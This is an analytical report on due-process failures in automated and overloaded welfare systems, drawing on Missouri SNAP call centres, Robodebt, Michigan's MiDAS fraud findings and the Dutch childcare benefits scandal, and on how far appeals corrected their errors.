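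Some people lose a benefit before anyone considers whether they qualify. In Missouri, applicants for food assistance under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) had to complete an interview within 30 days. Most had to phone a state call centre to do this, and the lines were so congested that many could not get through. Nearly half of the refusals were for failing to complete the interview or for a similar procedural reason.

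A refusal for a missed interview is difficult to appeal on its merits because it doesn't depend on whether the applicant qualified. She did miss the interview, and payslips proving that her income was low enough don't change that. She would need to prove that she called repeatedly and nobody answered. Some of the people who sued the state in *Holmes v. Knodell* had phoned ten to twenty times. The judge ruled that the system violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure.

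In *Due Process on Hold*, Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) used the court records to model the call centres. They call the problem "emergent arbitrariness", meaning that the unfairness came from overload and not from any one rule. An agency therefore can't fix it by deleting a rule, as it could with an averaging rule.

Erlang-A, the formula that federal guidance mentions for staffing call centres, assumes that a caller who hangs up will not call back. SNAP applicants do call back, because they need food and have nowhere else to apply, so abandoned calls lengthen later queues. In the model, a caller who hangs up may try again within hours, after some days, or not at all. A caller who gets through may finish the application or have to ring back later, for instance with more documents. Successful applicants either leave the programme eventually or return to the queue when they have to renew, which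 in Missouri was every six months.

When a call centre is permanently overloaded, the model's equations reduce to a simple balance:

people lost per day = new applicants + people renewing − successful calls

Suppose 600 new applicants and 200 people renewing enter the system each day, and staff can complete 500 cases. Then 300 people a day give up. If all callers try harder, the queue grows until 300 a day are dropping out again. Persistence affects who gets through, so advice to keep trying can help one applicant at the expense of another. Only more capacity or less demand changes how many people get through.

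At one Missouri call centre, 52 staff faced about 2,930 calls a day. The researchers estimate that only about 620 came from new applicants, with the rest from people redialling, following up or renewing. Callers who reached a person had typically waited almost two hours. The centre would need 194 staff to get the average wait below one minute according to the researchers' model, or 125 according to Erlang-A, a standard queueing model. The difference between the two methods ranged from zero at one of the four centres to 75 per cent at another. The researchers also estimate that renewing once a year instead of every six months could bring waits at the 52-person centre below two minutes without new staff.

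These estimates depend on assumptions about behaviour. The court records don't show who redialled, so the researchers tried a range of plausible redial rates. The model is more reliable for comparing remedies than for predicting exact waits, and it cannot show whether a particular applicant would have got through in 30 days. There is separate evidence that procedures like this exclude people who qualify. Daw and colleagues cite a field experiment in Los Angeles in which letting applicants phone for an interview when they chose raised approvals by 6 per cent.

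### Whether automation lowered the appeal rate

Very few people took Robodebt debts to the tribunal, but that alone doesn't show that automation reduced appeals. Perhaps few people appealed when officials calculated debts by hand. If Carney was the first to calculate an appeal rate of this kind, there is no earlier rate to compare it with.

Two sources give tribunal caseloads, but neither has a figure from before 2015 to serve as a baseline for the Robodebt scheme. The Guardian counted 2,699 appeals about Centrelink debts between March 2016 and March 2017, of which 960 ended with the debt set aside. That period falls within the scheme, and the count includes Centrelink debts of every kind. Even if all 400 or so Robodebt cases had arrived in that year, they would have made up only about 15 per cent of the total. The Administrative Review Council's figures begin in 2020–21, after the scheme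 had ended. First-stage social security applications fell from 13,013 that year to 8,740 in 2023–24.

Property owners in Cook County appealed 13 per cent of the valuations that software had produced, which is evidence that automation does not always lead to few appeals. However, an appeal to the assessor is closer to an internal review than to a tribunal case. The appeal records also begin only in 2021, the year the new algorithm reached Chicago, so it is not possible to tell from them whether owners appealed more or less often before.

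The number of decisions rose after automation. Carney, citing the royal commission, contrasts 20,000 manually calculated debts a year with 20,000 automated ones a week. The weekly pace can't have lasted, because 794,000 debts over 52 months averages about 183,000 a year, but that is still about nine times the manual figure. The table uses invented appeal rates to show how this increase affects the number of debts that nobody appeals.

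| | Debts a year | Appeal rate | Appeals | Debts nobody appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 20,000 | 1% | 200 | 19,800 |
| Automated, same appeal rate | 183,000 | 1% | 1,830 | 181,170 |
| Automated, lower appeal rate | 183,000 | 0.1% | 183 | 182,817 |

Higher volume alone adds more than 161,000 unappealed debts a year, while cutting the appeal rate to a tenth adds fewer than 1,700. Automation can therefore leave far more errors uncorrected even if people are as likely to appeal as before.

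A much higher appeal rate would have strained the tribunal. According to Carney, Robodebt cases made up 1 per cent of its first-stage social security work, which implies a total of about 40,000 cases. Appeals against 5 per cent of the Robodebt debts would have doubled that workload and still left 754,000 debts without an independent review.

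## What reversal rates show: Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Nobody knows how many unappealed Robodebt debts a reviewer would have cancelled, but Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 43,928 of them, or 70 per cent, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Appeals had settled only 4,955 fraud cases from the same period, according to a statement by the agency's parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

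By these counts, about 7 per cent of the fraud findings reached a decision on appeal. Even if every one of those appeals corrected a mistake, appeals corrected only about one wrong finding in ten, and the agency's own review corrected the other nine. Appeals' share of the corrections could be higher if some of the findings the agency reversed were correct.

### From a wage mismatch to a seized tax refund

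MiDAS, which decided fraud cases on its own from October 2013 to August 2015, looked for claimants whose reports did not match their employers' reports, according to the journalist Kruth's *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent*. Some of the mismatches arose because the software averaged quarterly wages. It also went through old claims, some from as far back as 2007, according to a Detroit Free Press investigation carried in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

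MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, through her online account with the agency, that did not describe the mismatch. A woman laid off halfway through a quarter could have explained the problem if she had seen the averaged wages. Answering yes to any question or missing the deadline to reply led to an automatic finding of fraud, according to Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a summary of a federal appeals ruling. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well* reports that claimants could be accused of fraud for choosing the option "I needed the money", which is true of almost anyone who claims unemployment benefit.

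Fraud requires intent, which the software could not judge. Legislative analyst Lowe noted in *Unemp. Benefit Reduction; Penalties* (2016) that MiDAS treated intentional and unintentional false information the same way. A claimant overpaid $1,000 by mistake had to repay $1,000, but a finding of fraud could add a penalty of four times that amount, for a total of $5,000 before interest. In 2014 the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases, over five times the yearly average.

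A fraud finding also stopped any benefits the person was receiving. Once the 30 days for an appeal had passed, the agency could take part of her pay directly from her employer and intercept her tax refunds, both without a court order.

The penalties went into a state fund, which grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review*, and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. When they considered a bill to require human review of fraud accusations, Lowe expected the bill to reduce the fund's revenue. The state therefore stood to lose money by finding its own mistakes, though that doesn't prove that anyone avoided looking for them.

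### Unread notices and closed appeals

People have little reason to check their online benefit account once they stop claiming. MiDAS often examined claims that had ended months or years earlier, so its questionnaires and decisions could sit unread in the account until the appeal deadline had passed.

This happened to Teddy Broe, a claimant in the Michigan Supreme Court case *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). In July 2014 the agency decided that he had not been eligible for the benefits he collected in 2013, and it eventually demanded more than $8,000, including penalties and interest. Broe appealed by letter in April 2015, explaining that he no longer used the account. The agency took his tax refunds in May and rejected his appeal as too late. It later reconsidered, decided in his favour in November and returned the money.

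Jason Doss told Bridge Michigan that he learned of the accusation against him in March 2015, when he found that the agency had taken part of his pay. He looked online and saw an $84,000 debt. It seemed to relate to benefits he had already defended successfully before an administrative law judge, who hears appeals against the agency's decisions.

Fraud notices went unread even before MiDAS. David Vela, an electrician, went back to work in 2010, and the agency accused him of fraud in 2012. Kruth reports that it sent the notice to the wrong address, but the Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*, a trade union account of his testimony to legislators, reports that the notice went to an online account he had stopped using. Either way, he first heard of the accusation when the agency began taking a quarter of his pay each week. He worked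 twelve hours a day, six days a week, to cover his bills. The agency kept taking the money until his hearing, where the judge cleared him. MiDAS made unread notices far more harmful by producing many more accusations.

In April 2016 the state's Auditor General concluded that the agency needed to explain its accusations better and gather more information before making them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) summarises the same audit and adds that inadequate notices in 2014 prevented people from appealing on time.

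Claimants who missed the 30-day deadline needed "good cause" to appeal late, and reviewers did not always accept that they had it. The Michigan Court of Appeals' *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity* records that Scott protested late against fraud notices from 2014, and that a judge, an appeals commission and a trial court all ruled against her. She argued that the time limit should not have started until she knew of the accusation. Otherwise, poor delivery of notices would reduce the number of appeals the agency had to answer.

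While her case was pending, another claimant won on a different argument. Frank Lucente took a full-time job in February 2010 but kept claiming benefits until June. In July he gave up his post office box and left no forwarding address. In December the agency mailed its decisions to the box, demanding $4,794 in benefits and $18,276 in fraud penalties. It began garnishing his wages in April 2014. Lucente accepted that he should repay the benefits, but said he did not know about the penalties until he phoned to ask what he owed. He appealed in January 2016, and eight days later the agency rejected the appeal as late. These facts come from the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Department of Licensing and Regulatory Affairs/Unemployment Insurance Agency v. Lucente*.

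A judge accepted Lucente's reason for being late but upheld the penalties. The appeals commission then cancelled them because the agency had left out a step. Michigan law requires a first decision, called a determination. If the claimant protests, the agency must review that decision and issue a redetermination. The claimant can appeal to a judge if the redetermination goes against her. The agency had started with a "redetermination", which denied Lucente the chance to protest.

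The Court of Appeals ruled in 2019 that this made no difference. In July 2021 the Michigan Supreme Court disagreed in *Department of Licensing and Regulatory Affairs/Unemployment Insurance Agency v Lucente*. It held that the agency must issue a determination first and that a "redetermination" without one was invalid. Michael Herzog, who had received similar notices in October 2017, won on the same ground. Justice Zahra, who dissented in part, thought the majority had put form above substance, since the notices had told both men what they were accused of, what they owed and how to appeal.

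Both men had in fact claimed benefits while working full-time, so their victory doesn't show how often MiDAS was wrong. The ruling gave anyone whose case had begun with a "redetermination" an argument that did not depend on finding old payslips. But it came more than ten years after Lucente's notices and almost six years after MiDAS stopped deciding cases alone.

### What the percentages count

Reversal figures for Michigan range from 41 to 93 per cent, because they cover different cases and different kinds of reversal.

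| Figure | Cases covered | Who looked again | What counts as a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | Fraud findings that people appealed | Administrative law judges | Reversed, changed, dismissed or sent back to the agency |
| 93% | The first 22,427 cases re-reviewed, all decided by the computer alone | The agency | Fraud finding reversed |
| 85% | 40,195 unappealed findings by the computer alone | The agency | Fraud finding reversed |
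| 44% | 22,589 unappealed findings that the computer began and an investigator then handled | The agency | Fraud finding reversed |
| 41% | Agency decisions of all kinds before judges, year to September 2016 | Administrative law judges | Reversed or changed |

Judges upheld the agency in only 8 per cent of fraud appeals, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), which describes the Auditor General's report of February 2016. The other 92 per cent covers only findings that people appealed, and it includes cases that judges sent back without deciding that the claimant was innocent, though news reports and the trade union presented it as an error rate.

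The agency could still take money from people whose cases had been sent back to it. In December 2014 it told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910 in benefits and penalties. He appealed on time, and the hearing system returned the case to the agency. In June 2015, before deciding the case again, the agency took his tax refund. On 30 September it declared its findings void and repaid him. He had been entitled to every payment and had hidden nothing. Statistics that count returned cases as losses for the agency can therefore include people who are still waiting for help.

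Most of the apparent improvement from 92 to 41 per cent could come from the way the two figures are defined. The lower figure covers ordinary disputes as well as fraud, comes from a period after automatic fraud findings had stopped, and leaves out cases that judges dismissed or returned. The auditor's report allows a better comparison for non-fraud cases, because it shows that judges upheld the agency in 21 per cent of them and reversed, changed, dismissed or returned the other 79 per cent. By that measure, the agency did badly in ordinary appeals too. The Talent Investment Agency offered the 41 per cent as context for its review and pointed out that hearings often bring out facts the agency did not have.

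The reversal rate fell from 93 to 85 per cent as the agency reviewed more cases. If the first 22,427 cases are part of the final 40,195, the agency reversed about 20,860 findings in the first group and about 13,300 of the remaining 17,768, or about 75 per cent of the later cases. Applying the early rate to all 40,195 of the computer's decisions would have overstated the number of reversals by more than 3,000.

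The 44 per cent covers cases with some human involvement, but investigators often worked with the same faulty evidence as the software. In May 2017, with about half of these cases reviewed, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported that 72 per cent of the reversals were due to averaged quarterly wages. In another 15 per cent, staff reached the claimant and obtained new information. In 7.5 per cent, the information had arrived after the original decision, but nobody had used it to correct the mistake.

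Michigan is unusual because these figures let us compare the appealed findings with the unappealed ones. The very high reversal rate on appeal could have meant that only people with strong cases were appealing, but the later review found that most people who had not appealed had strong cases too. The appeal results were a reliable warning here, although nobody could have known how reliable until the agency reopened the other files.

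### Overpaid, but not dishonest

Claimants could still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. The Talent Investment Agency wrote that in most of the reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. They still had to repay the benefits, but the agency had been wrong to call them fraudsters and add the penalty.

This helps explain why the agency refunded only $20.8 million, an average of about $470 for each reversed finding. Many people had also never paid the penalty. The agency owed a refund in 13 per cent of the investigated cases reversed by May 2017.

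The agency's claim that most people had been overpaid is hard to check because the agency was judging its own files. In the investigated cases, it attributed only 5 per cent of the reversals to a finding that there had been no overpayment. But it counted cases involving averaged wages separately, and the averaging alone may have created some of the overpayments in those cases.

The agency's method could also exaggerate the number of mistakes. After the US Department of Labor ruled out using averaged wages, staff reversed findings based on them unless the employer supplied weekly records, which employers were often slow to provide. Some people who had worked while claiming may therefore have escaped a penalty. The agency was right to drop accusations it could not prove, but dropping them is weaker evidence of innocence than a payslip would be. If only half of the 43,928 reversed findings were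 wrong, appeals could have corrected as many as 18 per cent of the errors instead of 10, which would still have left more than four in five uncorrected.

### What led to the mass reversals

Administrative law judges found faults in MiDAS within seven months of its launch. In August 2013 a landscaping worker named Robert Kester quit his job and reported this accurately to the agency, which refused him benefits. MiDAS then generated a fraud accusation against him, which Judge Winston Wheaton threw out on 29 April 2014, blaming "a glitch" in the new system. The agency's representative agreed at the hearing that Kester had committed no fraud. The Detroit Free Press investigation describes several similar rulings. In July another judge wrote that MiDAS could not read the facts that claimants had submitted. In January 2015 a third judge explained that this was partly because the agency stored faxed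 forms in a separate system that MiDAS could not read.

These judges could see the errors because they heard each case afresh and claimants brought their own copies of the missing records. An official who looked only at MiDAS would have found no sign that the claimant had sent anything. George Patterson, a millwright, had noted his jobs, benefit payments and confirmation numbers in a ledger. He used $2,000 he had set aside for taxes to hire a lawyer, fought an $18,000 demand and won. Someone with worse records or no savings might have lost an equally good case.

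The agency nevertheless let MiDAS decide cases alone until 7 August 2015, more than 15 months after the Kester ruling. If the system produced its findings at a steady pace, about 27,700 of the 40,195 unappealed ones came after that ruling. If the overall reversal rate also applied to them, about 23,500 were wrong. The true number depends on how the findings were spread over the period, but a prompt response to the first rulings could have protected thousands of people.

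Winning an appeal did not always end the matter. Patterson received a second fraud finding for the same period of unemployment. Daniel Di Gregorio told the Detroit Free Press that letters accusing him of fraud kept coming after a judge had ruled in his case (*Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency*). A backlog also delayed other people's appeals. It peaked at more than 26,000 unemployment appeals in April 2015, and 23,000 people were still waiting for a hearing that July, according to FOX 17's *Judge expresses frustration with unemployment agency* (2015).

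The Detroit Free Press' *Judges feel pressured after blasting Michigan jobless agency* (2017) reports that some managers reacted to the rulings by complaining repeatedly about the judges to a senior official in the hearing system. The official then put pressure on judges who criticised the agency and MiDAS too strongly. One of the agency's lawyers asked for "appropriate action" against a judge. Another judge complained that the agency had him on a "hit list" and that he could no longer hear fraud cases. The newspaper drew on e-mails and written decisions that it obtained from a government insider and through freedom of information requests.

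The e-mails are strong evidence that managers tried to influence the hearing system, but they do not show that any judge changed a ruling. Judges were still rejecting most of the fraud findings that reached them. If the pressure had worked, the reversal rate would have fallen even though the agency's decisions had not improved, and the auditor would have had less reason for alarm.

It is hard to establish why the agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The Labor Department's letter, Bauserman's lawsuit and both audits came later, so none can have been the immediate cause, although federal officials may have raised their concerns before they wrote. By that August, the agency had a large backlog and had faced more than a year of critical rulings and months of local news reports about people wrongly accused.

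The causes of the later review are clearer. In 2016, after the audits and with lawsuits pending, the agency re-examined more than 20,000 cases decided by computer alone. When the 93 per cent figure became public in December, Congressman Sander Levin called for a review of every automatic finding from the period. That month the legislature also passed a law barring penalties for a "computer identified discrepancy" unless a person had examined the evidence of intent, according to MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522*. On 6 January 2017 the agency extended its review to cases that staff had handled. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), which announced the extension, quoted Levin as "very pleased".

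A federal lawsuit added to the pressure. In January 2017 a federal court halted collections in the disputed fraud cases. The agency settled on 1 February, when the review of about 50,000 cases was already under way. It agreed to send fraud decisions by post as well as e-mail and to ensure that wage records could be tied to particular weeks, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). Levin's demand and the lawsuit came so close together that their effects cannot be separated.

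Individual appeals led directly to few of the review's reversals. Of the 6,872 investigated cases that the agency had reversed by May 2017, the hearing system had sent back only 0.5 per cent, or about 34. The federal objection to averaged wages accounted for about 4,950, nearly the same number as the fraud cases that appeals had settled over the whole period. But appeals provided much of the evidence for the people who eventually forced the agency to act. The auditor drew his 8 per cent figure from them, and journalists later used the written rulings.

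### Years of litigation over compensation

Bauserman sued on behalf of everyone in his position on 9 September 2015, three weeks before the agency cleared him. The agency asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the appeal system had worked because he had appealed, the agency had reversed its decision and he had his money back. Bauserman complained that the agency had taken the money before giving him a fair chance to answer the accusation.

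The courts spent years deciding whether Bauserman could sue. In 2017 the Court of Appeals ruled that he had filed too late. In 2019 the state Supreme Court held that the six-month limit ran from the day the agency took his property, not the day it sent the decision. This meant Bauserman and Broe had filed in time, but a third plaintiff, Karl Williams, had not. In July 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for such a breach of their constitutional rights. The majority held that an existing remedy would rule out damages only if it protected the right at least as well as a lawsuit. The benefits statute let people challenge a decision, but the majority found that it gave no adequate remedy for the seizure. Justice Viviano argued in dissent that only the legislature could create a right to damages.

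Three months later, on 20 October 2022, the Michigan Department of Attorney General announced that the state had agreed to pay $20 million. This money was separate from the earlier refunds, which critics had called inadequate because they left out late fees, court costs and other losses. The court held a hearing on preliminary approval of the agreement in January 2023, more than seven years after Bauserman sued and nine years after MiDAS began accusing people.

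In a federal case, *Cahoo*, another group of claimants sued agency officials and the companies that had worked on MiDAS. The officials argued that they could not have known how constitutional rules applied to such new technology, and that people could appeal afterwards. In January 2019 a federal appeals court rejected that defence for the claim about fair procedure, but dismissed two other constitutional claims. The judges wrote that "every reasonable agency employee" should have known that penalties required adequate notice, according to the Associated Press' *State loses key ruling in lawsuit over bogus jobless fraud* (2019). The ruling assumed that the claimants' account was true and only allowed the case to continue. The same court was still deciding appeals in the case in June 2023, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023).

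During the pandemic, the agency again collected money from people while their appeals were pending. In August 2022 a state judge ordered it to stop taking money from people who were still disputing alleged overpayments, according to Michigan Public's *Judge orders state to stop seizing allegedly-overpaid unemployment benefits* (2022). In October 2025 the agency's director defended its collection of overpayments, writing that state law and federal rules require it to recover the money (Palmer, 2025, *ICYMI*).

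Michigan legislators have also changed the rules on notices and late appeals. They amended the appeals section of the *Michigan Employment Security Act* again, effective 17 July 2026. The previous version required the agency to check tax, driver and postal records for a more recent address before sending a fraud finding. A person with good cause had up to three years to ask the agency to reconsider a fraud finding, compared with one year for other decisions. Those rules would have helped someone like Vela, whose notice went astray two years before the agency began taking his wages. Lucente, who appealed five years after his notices, would still have been too late.

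## When the reviewer shares the error: Dutch childcare benefits and South African relief grants

An appeal can correct an error only if the reviewer has the information to see it and the authority to fix it. Judges in Michigan could see MiDAS's mistakes because they heard each case afresh and claimants brought records the software had missed. Dutch parents who challenged childcare benefit debts also reached independent judges, and some could prove most of what they had spent. They still lost, because the judges applied the same rule as the agency. In South Africa, people refused a relief grant could appeal to a separate tribunal but could not give it new evidence.

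### How a small gap cost a whole year's benefit

Dutch parents buy childcare from a registered centre or childminder, and the state pays part of the cost, depending on their income. The Tax Authority pays this benefit in advance, based on the parents' own estimate and with little initial checking. Parents must pay the rest themselves and be able to prove they did so.

The checks came later, sometimes years later. According to the Raad van State's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the authority decided between 2009 and 2014 to reclaim benefits for 2005 to 2009. Until 2012 it usually paid the money to the parents, who had to pass it on to the childminder, and many parents had kept no records.

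The authority took an "all or nothing" approach. A parent who could not prove that she had paid the full cost of childcare for a year had no right to any benefit for that year, so she had to return all of it. Missing proof of the hours of care could have the same result, according to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021). (The commission advises European governments on constitutional law.)

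In 2019 the average family had €6,500 in eligible childcare costs, of which the benefit covered €4,700 and the parents paid €1,800. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a mother with these costs who could prove every payment except €200 of her own contribution would have to repay the full €4,700. If the authority instead scaled her benefit to the €6,300 she could prove, she would keep about €4,555 and repay €145, so the all-or-nothing rule makes her debt about 32 times as large.

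The table shows the amounts in some of the cases that reached the highest court. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parents owed the full amount in the third column.

| Ruling | Benefit year | Benefit received | Amount not accounted for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | 2008 | €60,000 | €58,400 | 97% |
| June 2016 | 2013 | €16,561 | €3,101 | 19% |
| August 2016 | 2014 | €34,500 | €10,001 | 29% |
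| October 2019 | 2014 | €15,937 | €2,174 | 14% |
| October 2019 | 2015 | €15,937 | €8,016 | 50% |

### How the highest court adopted the rule

Parents could file an objection with the authority, which would review its own decision, and then appeal to a district court. They could appeal that court's ruling to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State (Raad van State), the country's highest general administrative court.

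The Division had no childcare benefit cases before 2008. The first row of the table comes from one of its earliest rulings on the all-or-nothing rule, in which the parents could account for only €1,600 of €60,000. The Childcare Act did not specify what should happen when parents failed to account for all the money, and the judges accepted the authority's interpretation. That interpretation made little difference in this case, since a proportionate debt would have been €58,400 instead of €60,000, but it also applied to parents who could account for much more of the money.

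Those parents began to appear regularly at the end of 2012. The Division kept to the rule, reasoning that the parents' own contribution was a core condition of the benefit. The authority argued that parents would have no financial incentive to pay their share if the worst they risked was having to pay it later. This was a reasonable concern, because the authority could check few families and the risk of getting caught was low. That could justify some penalty, but it doesn't explain why a parent who had missed €200 should lose as much as one who had paid nothing.

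Parliament also wanted tougher enforcement. In 2013 the public learned that organised criminals had brought people to the Netherlands to register as residents, claim housing and healthcare benefits, and leave again. The Division's judges later recalled that concern about fraud had influenced their thinking.

Between 2008 and 2020 the Division received 1,875 childcare benefit appeals and ruled on 1,591. About 1,000 of those rulings concerned benefits that the authority had cut to zero. Parents won on some other questions, but the Division upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

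### Winning an appeal and still owing the money

The district courts examined their own record in a separate review. *Procesrechtelijke lessen uit de Toeslagenaffaire* (Schuurmans, 2021), a law professor's commentary on that review, reports that childcare benefits made up only 1.4 per cent of the courts' administrative cases from 2010 to 2019. Some judges saw such a case only occasionally. The courts assigned fewer than 1 per cent of childcare benefit cases to a panel of several judges, compared with 5 to 10 per cent of administrative cases generally, which suggests they thought the law was simple.

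District judges upheld just over a third of parents' appeals, a higher share than in comparable social security cases. But in 30 per cent of these successful appeals, the judge left the legal effects of the decision in place. This can happen when an agency gave poor reasons for its decision but supplies better ones in court. The judge annuls the decision, but the parent still owes the debt.

Out of 100 appeals, about 34 would therefore count as successes, but about 10 of those would change nothing for the parent. The other 24 or so might have changed the result. The true number could be lower, because the review could not establish how often judges settled the amount themselves rather than sending the case back to the authority.

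Parents withdrew about another quarter of the appeals, mostly before the hearing. The reviewers thought that many did so because they could not get legal help or pay the court fee. Others withdrew because the authority had conceded, often after examining the case properly only shortly before the hearing and discovering its mistake. The courts did not record why parents withdrew, so the statistics do not distinguish between the two groups.

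Dutch administrative judges had also come to favour settling disputes for good, so that people would not have to go through the process again. Lawyers for the parents told the reviewers that this had let the authority off too lightly. They wanted judges to send back more badly prepared cases, because repeated returns would have pressed the authority to fix its procedures. Schuurmans largely agrees. When judges repair bad decisions one at a time, the agency has less reason to stop making them, although sending a case back makes the parent wait longer.

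### Two district courts that resisted

Judges in Rotterdam openly rejected the all-or-nothing rule. In July 2013 they held that it did not follow from the law and that they could test whether a demand was proportionate. In April 2014 they refused to apply the authority's implementing rules because these conflicted with the statute. The authority appealed, and the Division overturned the rulings each time.

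The Rotterdam court also wrote to the Division. Judges from both levels discussed the letter at an informal meeting in February 2014, and the Division then debated it internally but did not change its position. The Division never replied to the letter or addressed Rotterdam's arguments in its rulings. The Raad van State now calls this a missed opportunity.

Judges in The Hague were more generous in deciding what counted as proof of payment, without disputing the rule itself. For instance, if a judge accepted a childminder's statement as proof of the missing €200, a mother could keep her benefit without any change in the law. The judges also tied their reasoning closely to the facts of each case.

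The authority often let such rulings stand. Its representatives told the district courts' reviewers that they were less likely to appeal if other parents could not rely on the ruling. The Hague's method therefore worked for the parents whose cases it heard partly because its rulings did not help anyone else. A Rotterdam ruling could have helped thousands of families, so the authority had a strong reason to get it overturned.

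Schuurmans thinks the legal system needs some judges to challenge bad rules, since otherwise nobody would, and others to find individual solutions, so that people in court don't have to wait for a rule to change. She warns that if the system relies only on individual solutions, everyone affected has to go to court, which is hardest on those least able to do so.

### What the judges could not see

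Parents often arrived in court without having had a proper internal review. The authority had dismissed many objections as obviously inadmissible or unfounded, which allowed it to skip the hearing. Its decisions often consisted of standard paragraphs with no reasons specific to the case. The files it sent to the courts were regularly incomplete, and more documents arrived very late.

The Division generally trusted those files. De Bock, an advocate general at the Dutch Supreme Court, says in *Quality of court decisions in childcare allowance cases* that its judges assumed they had received everything and did not look hard enough into parents' claims that they had already sent certain evidence. Her criticism draws on the Raad van State's *Verslag van de werkgroep rechterlijke oordeelsvorming* (2021), a study based on interviews with parents, lawyers, officials and judges. The *Verslag* describes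 itself as exploratory and cautions against drawing firm conclusions from the interviews, but the district courts found the same problem with incomplete files. According to the Venice Commission, the authority also seems to have withheld its general instructions to staff from the files.

A judge who sees an incomplete file may conclude that the parent never sent the proof. This problem was separate from the all-or-nothing rule. If the missing page showed that a mother had paid the final €200, she was entitled to her full benefit even under the strictest interpretation of that rule, and a judge with the full file could have ruled in her favour.

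The judges also had a misleading picture of what happened after they ruled. When they asked about the consequences for a family, the authority's representatives always answered that parents could have a payment plan based on what they could afford, and that after 24 monthly instalments the authority would not collect the rest. On those terms, a parent who could spare €100 a month would pay only €2,400 of a €15,937 debt. The judges concluded that the burden was manageable.

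It often was not. The authority's calculation of what people could afford ignored some of their other debts, so a parent could have a plan and still face forced collection. The plan was also closed to anyone whom the authority accused of intent or gross negligence. According to the parliamentary inquiry, as cited by the Venice Commission, the authority put 25,000 to 35,000 people in that category between 2012 and 2019, and 94 per cent of these accusations were unjustified. (That figure includes cases in which the authority had not properly recorded its reasons or had not told the parents what they were.)

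The division of work between courts made this harder to discover. Administrative judges ruled on the benefit and the demand for repayment, while civil courts handled disputes over collection. The judges who approved the debts therefore rarely saw how the authority collected them.

### Partial corrections before 2019

From about 2015, more of the Division's cases involved small shortfalls, and its judges grew more uneasy about the rule. They debated it intensively in 2014 and 2016 but kept it both times. Some of the judges and lawyers who took part later said that colleagues had heavily emphasized consistency and that it was hard to raise discomfort with particular outcomes.

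The Division softened the authority's practice instead. In June 2016 it ruled that the authority could go back no more than five years and could not reclaim a benefit over trivial differences between the cost of care and the proven payments. It also barred the authority from reclaiming money if it had done nothing with a parent's documents for at least three years after receiving them.

It also encouraged settlements. Since 2015 about 100 cases had ended in a deal at the hearing, such as a new decision on better terms or a personal payment plan. Nobody registered these settlements or told the district courts about them, so judges there kept applying the rule without knowing that the Division often avoided it. The Raad van State accepts that the settlements helped the families concerned but probably delayed a general solution.

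One group of parents did win an important ruling. The authority had suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud and abruptly stopped the benefits of families who used it. The Venice Commission reports that the authority's fraud team assumed 80 per cent of recipients were "bad" but found no fraud. The parents lost their objections and their cases in the district court. In March 2017 the Division ruled that the authority had acted carelessly and had broken the rules on suspending payments.

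Only a few of the families had appealed all the way to the Division. The national ombudsman investigated the cases of 232 families and recommended compensation that August, but the authority did not offer it and expected parents to apply for damages themselves. The authority's chief legal adviser, who was senior enough to act on the ruling, wrote an internal memo about the problems it had exposed. The accounting firm PwC later traced what happened to the memo and concluded that the authority had ultimately done nothing with it.

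### The reversal of October 2019

On 23 October 2019 the Division abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in two rulings. It held that the authority had to weigh the consequences for the family when deciding both how much benefit a parent was entitled to and how much to reclaim. It cited the number of similar cases it had seen over the years, and reports by the ombudsman and a government advisory council that enforcement was pushing families into serious financial trouble.

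One of the rulings concerned the couple in the last two rows of the table, who had received €15,937 in each of two years. A proportionate decision could reduce their debt for 2014 from €15,937 to around €2,174. For 2015 they could account for only about half, so they would still have to repay about €8,000. Families who had come closest to complying gained the most, and the Raad van State acknowledges that parents who could prove nothing would have owed the same under either rule.

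The Division also allowed parents who had already lost to ask the authority to reconsider their cases under the new interpretation. This made the ruling useful to far more people than the couple who had won it, although parents who had been through years of litigation still had to make another request.

The change came more than six years after Rotterdam's first ruling. From 2014 to 2019 the Division issued 981 childcare benefit rulings. Not all of them involved the all-or-nothing rule, but many parents lost cases they might have won under an interpretation other judges had already worked out. In November 2021 the Division apologised for failing to give parents the protection they were entitled to expect.

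### Whether the judges had a choice

The Division's president defended it in January 2021, after the parliamentary inquiry accused the courts of helping to keep a ruthless policy in place. Van Ettekoven argues in *Tussen wet en recht* (2021) that the judges were caught between the statute and a fair outcome. Article 26 of the general benefits act stated that a person who had received too much "shall owe the entire amount of the recovery". The act had no general hardship clause allowing exceptions in harsh cases, and the Dutch constitution forbids judges to review whether acts of parliament are constitutional. He writes that judges cannot use the principle of proportionality to create discretion where a statute leaves none.

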